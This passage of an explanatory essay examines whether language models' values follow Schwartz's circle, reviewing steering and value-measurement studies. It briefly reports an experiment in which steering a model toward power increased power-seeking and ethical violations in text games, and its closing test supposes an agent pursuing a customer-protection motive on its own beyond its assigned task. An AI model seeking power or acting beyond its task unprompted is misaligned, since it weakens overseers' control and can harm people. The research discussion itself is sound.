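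Unlike tuning, greater size strengthens the match with the circle. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the CAA correlation rose from 0.25 in the 0.8-billion-parameter base model to 0.46 in the 9-billion-parameter one. General ability is a poor predictor of the correlation across families, since Gemma-4-31B scored 0.38, below the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B. The best-known assistants might match the circle better because of their size or worse because of their training. Outsiders can't check this because steering requires access to a model's activations.

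Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) did find a rough circle in instruction-tuned models. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, they collected replies to more than 26,000 opening questions from real conversations with AI models, with and without an instruction to prioritise a value. From these replies they derived two directions for each of Schwartz's ten values, one for when a model expresses the value unprompted and one for when it has been told to.

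The two directions overlapped. For each of the ten values in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Han and colleagues took the part that the two directions shared and plotted it on a plane, which captured 72.5% of the variation. Values from the same higher-order group tended to cluster. The fit with Schwartz's circle was strong for the four groups (R² of about 0.6 to 0.7) and better than chance for the ten values. The ten-value result is more convincing, because four groups can be arranged around a circle in only three orders, ignoring rotation and reflection, so a random arrangement would match Schwartz's order one time in three.

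The contrast between the unprompted and prompted directions did not form a circle. This suggests that the circle reflects the model's understanding of what the values mean, which it uses both when it speaks for itself and when it follows an instruction. The part the two directions share also produced most of the effect in unprompted replies. Steering with the unprompted direction raised scores on an English version of Schwartz's questionnaire by 1.86 points on a six-point scale, but by only 0.23 points after the researchers removed the shared part. So a circle in the activations may again reflect knowledge about values, even when nobody has given the model a role.

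### Do neighbours rise and opposites fall?

To test whether these directions affect answers, Abootorabi and colleagues steered each model towards one value at a time and tested it on the other 19. For each question, the model chose between an answer that expressed the tested value and a neutral one. If the circle holds, steering towards caring should make the model more likely to choose answers that express concern for everyone and less likely to choose answers that express dominance.

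This resembles the experiment in which Maio and colleagues raised the importance of one value and measured the effect on others. With the methods based on activations, the effect generally declined with distance on the circle. The rank correlation between closeness and average effect was 0.33 to 0.83 on Qwen3.5-9B and 0.43 to 0.99 on another base model, Llama-3.1-8B. With the methods based on answers, the correlation was 0.08 to 0.20 on Qwen and negative on Llama.

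The scores are relative, so they do not show that steering towards one value made the model choose its opposite less often. Before the analysis, the researchers subtracted the average effect of steering towards each value and the average effect on each tested value. Suppose that steering towards caring raises concern by 9 points and dominance by 1, when both would be expected to rise by 5. The adjusted effects are +4 and −4, although the model now chooses both kinds of answer more often. Centred human ratings are also relative.

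There are two further reasons for caution. The test questions came from the same labelled arguments as the directions, so overlapping labels could again make neighbouring values look compatible. On Llama, the methods based on answers were also weaker, raising the target value by 6.0 to 7.5 points, compared with more than 17 for three of the other four. They may have affected the target too little to produce a clear pattern in the other values.

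Still, the results go beyond the questionnaires. Rozen and colleagues showed that models can describe a person devoted to one value. Abootorabi and colleagues changed the activations without putting any character in the prompt, and neighbouring values moved together. The relations between values are therefore part of how these models produce answers. They did not steer assistant principles such as helpfulness or honesty. One could test the usual placements of these principles on the circle by finding a direction for each in the same way and checking which of the 20 values it most resembles.

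### Other values, other structures

Schwartz's values might be the wrong ones for AI even if a circle is the right shape. In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead used language models to identify the values expressed in a large collection of AI-written text. They then measured these values in 33 instruction-tuned models, each with 21 different prompts, and grouped the values whose scores rose and fell together.

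| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Social responsibility | Equity, empathy, teamwork |
| Risk-taking | Boldness, adventure, change |
| Rule-following | Order, responsibility, prudence |
| Self-competence | Confidence, achievement, recognition |
| Rationality | Objectivity, logic, reliance on evidence |

These groups also form a circle. Risk-taking is opposite rule-following, much as openness to change is opposite conservation in Schwartz's theory. But social responsibility, which mixes benevolence with universalism, is close to rule-following. A model that is high in social responsibility also tends to be high in rule-following, as one might expect from training that rewards both.

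Ye and colleagues report that their system fits models better than Schwartz's. On one index, where 1 is a perfect fit and researchers usually look for at least 0.9, it scored 0.68, compared with 0.56 for Schwartz's four groups and 0.23 for his ten values. All three fits are poor, and Schwartz's system did slightly better on a measure of error. The new system also had an advantage, because the researchers derived it from half of the measurements and tested it on the other half, whereas they assigned the same terms to Schwartz's values only by similarity of meaning. Much of the variation also came from prompts that told the models what to value, so the new circle may partly describe how models play characters.

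Replacing Schwartz's circle with this one would still not explain why honesty and kindness conflict. Empathy belongs to the social responsibility group and objectivity to the rationality group. These groups correlate positively across models, yet empathy and objectivity still conflict when a proud writer asks for an opinion on a weak chapter.

In *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that models do not relate values as people do. They measured 17 values, such as resilience, breadth of interest and social cynicism, in two small instruction-tuned models under many roles and steering settings. From the results they inferred a causal graph, whose arrows show which values should change when another changes. They compared this graph with a reference graph based on Schwartz's theory.

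In new tests, values changed 57% to 74% of the time when the models' own graphs marked them as affected, and 43% to 51% of the time when the reference graph did. But GPT-4o drew the reference graph, so it reflects one model's reading of the theory, not measurements of people. Schwartz's circle has no arrows, and most of the 17 values are not on it. The test also counted only whether a value changed, whereas the circle predicts whether it should rise or fall. In one of the models, assigning a role changed 14.6 of the 17 values on average, which makes it hard to tell affected values from unaffected ones. The study gives some reason to measure a model's value structure instead of assuming a human one, but it does not show that the circle fails in models.

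### From stable priorities to competing motives

There is some evidence that models have stable value profiles. Ye and colleagues measured each model's values with general prompts and again with prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, and the two sets of measurements correlated at 0.87 on average within a model. But assigned roles changed priorities greatly in the staged conflicts between opposite values, and models' stated values can differ from their choices.

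In Schwartz's explanation of the circle, conflicts between people's actions shape their priorities. Even a language model with a perfectly stable value profile would fit this explanation only if it also had competing motives. These motives must at least be goals that persist and guide what the model does, but they need not involve feelings.

Developers, by contrast, can train a model to give high priority to almost any set of values, even opposites such as self-direction and security. A person who tried to live by both might come to care less about one of them, but an assistant that starts most conversations afresh doesn't build up the experience that might cause this change.

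A language model's training may be the nearest equivalent to the human conflicts behind Schwartz's circle, because a reply that scores well on helpfulness can score badly on harmlessness. But which principles compete depends on the examples and scores that developers choose, so the pattern of conflicts need not follow the circle.

Steering experiments give better evidence about a model's motives when they measure what it does. Han and colleagues had a model play text-based games that track power-seeking and ethical violations. Steering it towards power increased both, and steering it towards benevolence reduced both. Steering therefore affects behaviour in a simulated world as well as answers to questionnaires. But because the researchers caused these changes by steering the model, the result does not show that it pursues power or anyone's welfare when left alone.

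Schwartz's remark that people pursue competing values at different times suggests a test. Suppose an AI agent preparing a company's accounts under a tight deadline notices a fault that could harm customers. It finishes the accounts first and then has time to spare, but nobody mentions the fault. If protecting customers is one of its motives, it should return to the problem without a reminder, and try another way of warning people if the first one fails. A model that merely responds to whatever value the latest request brings up would be less likely to do so. Researchers could run many such tasks with neighbouring and opposite values, and measure how often an agent that pursues one value never returns to the other. If this happened more often with opposite values than with neighbouring ones, even when the tasks were equally demanding, Schwartz's explanation would have some support in AI.
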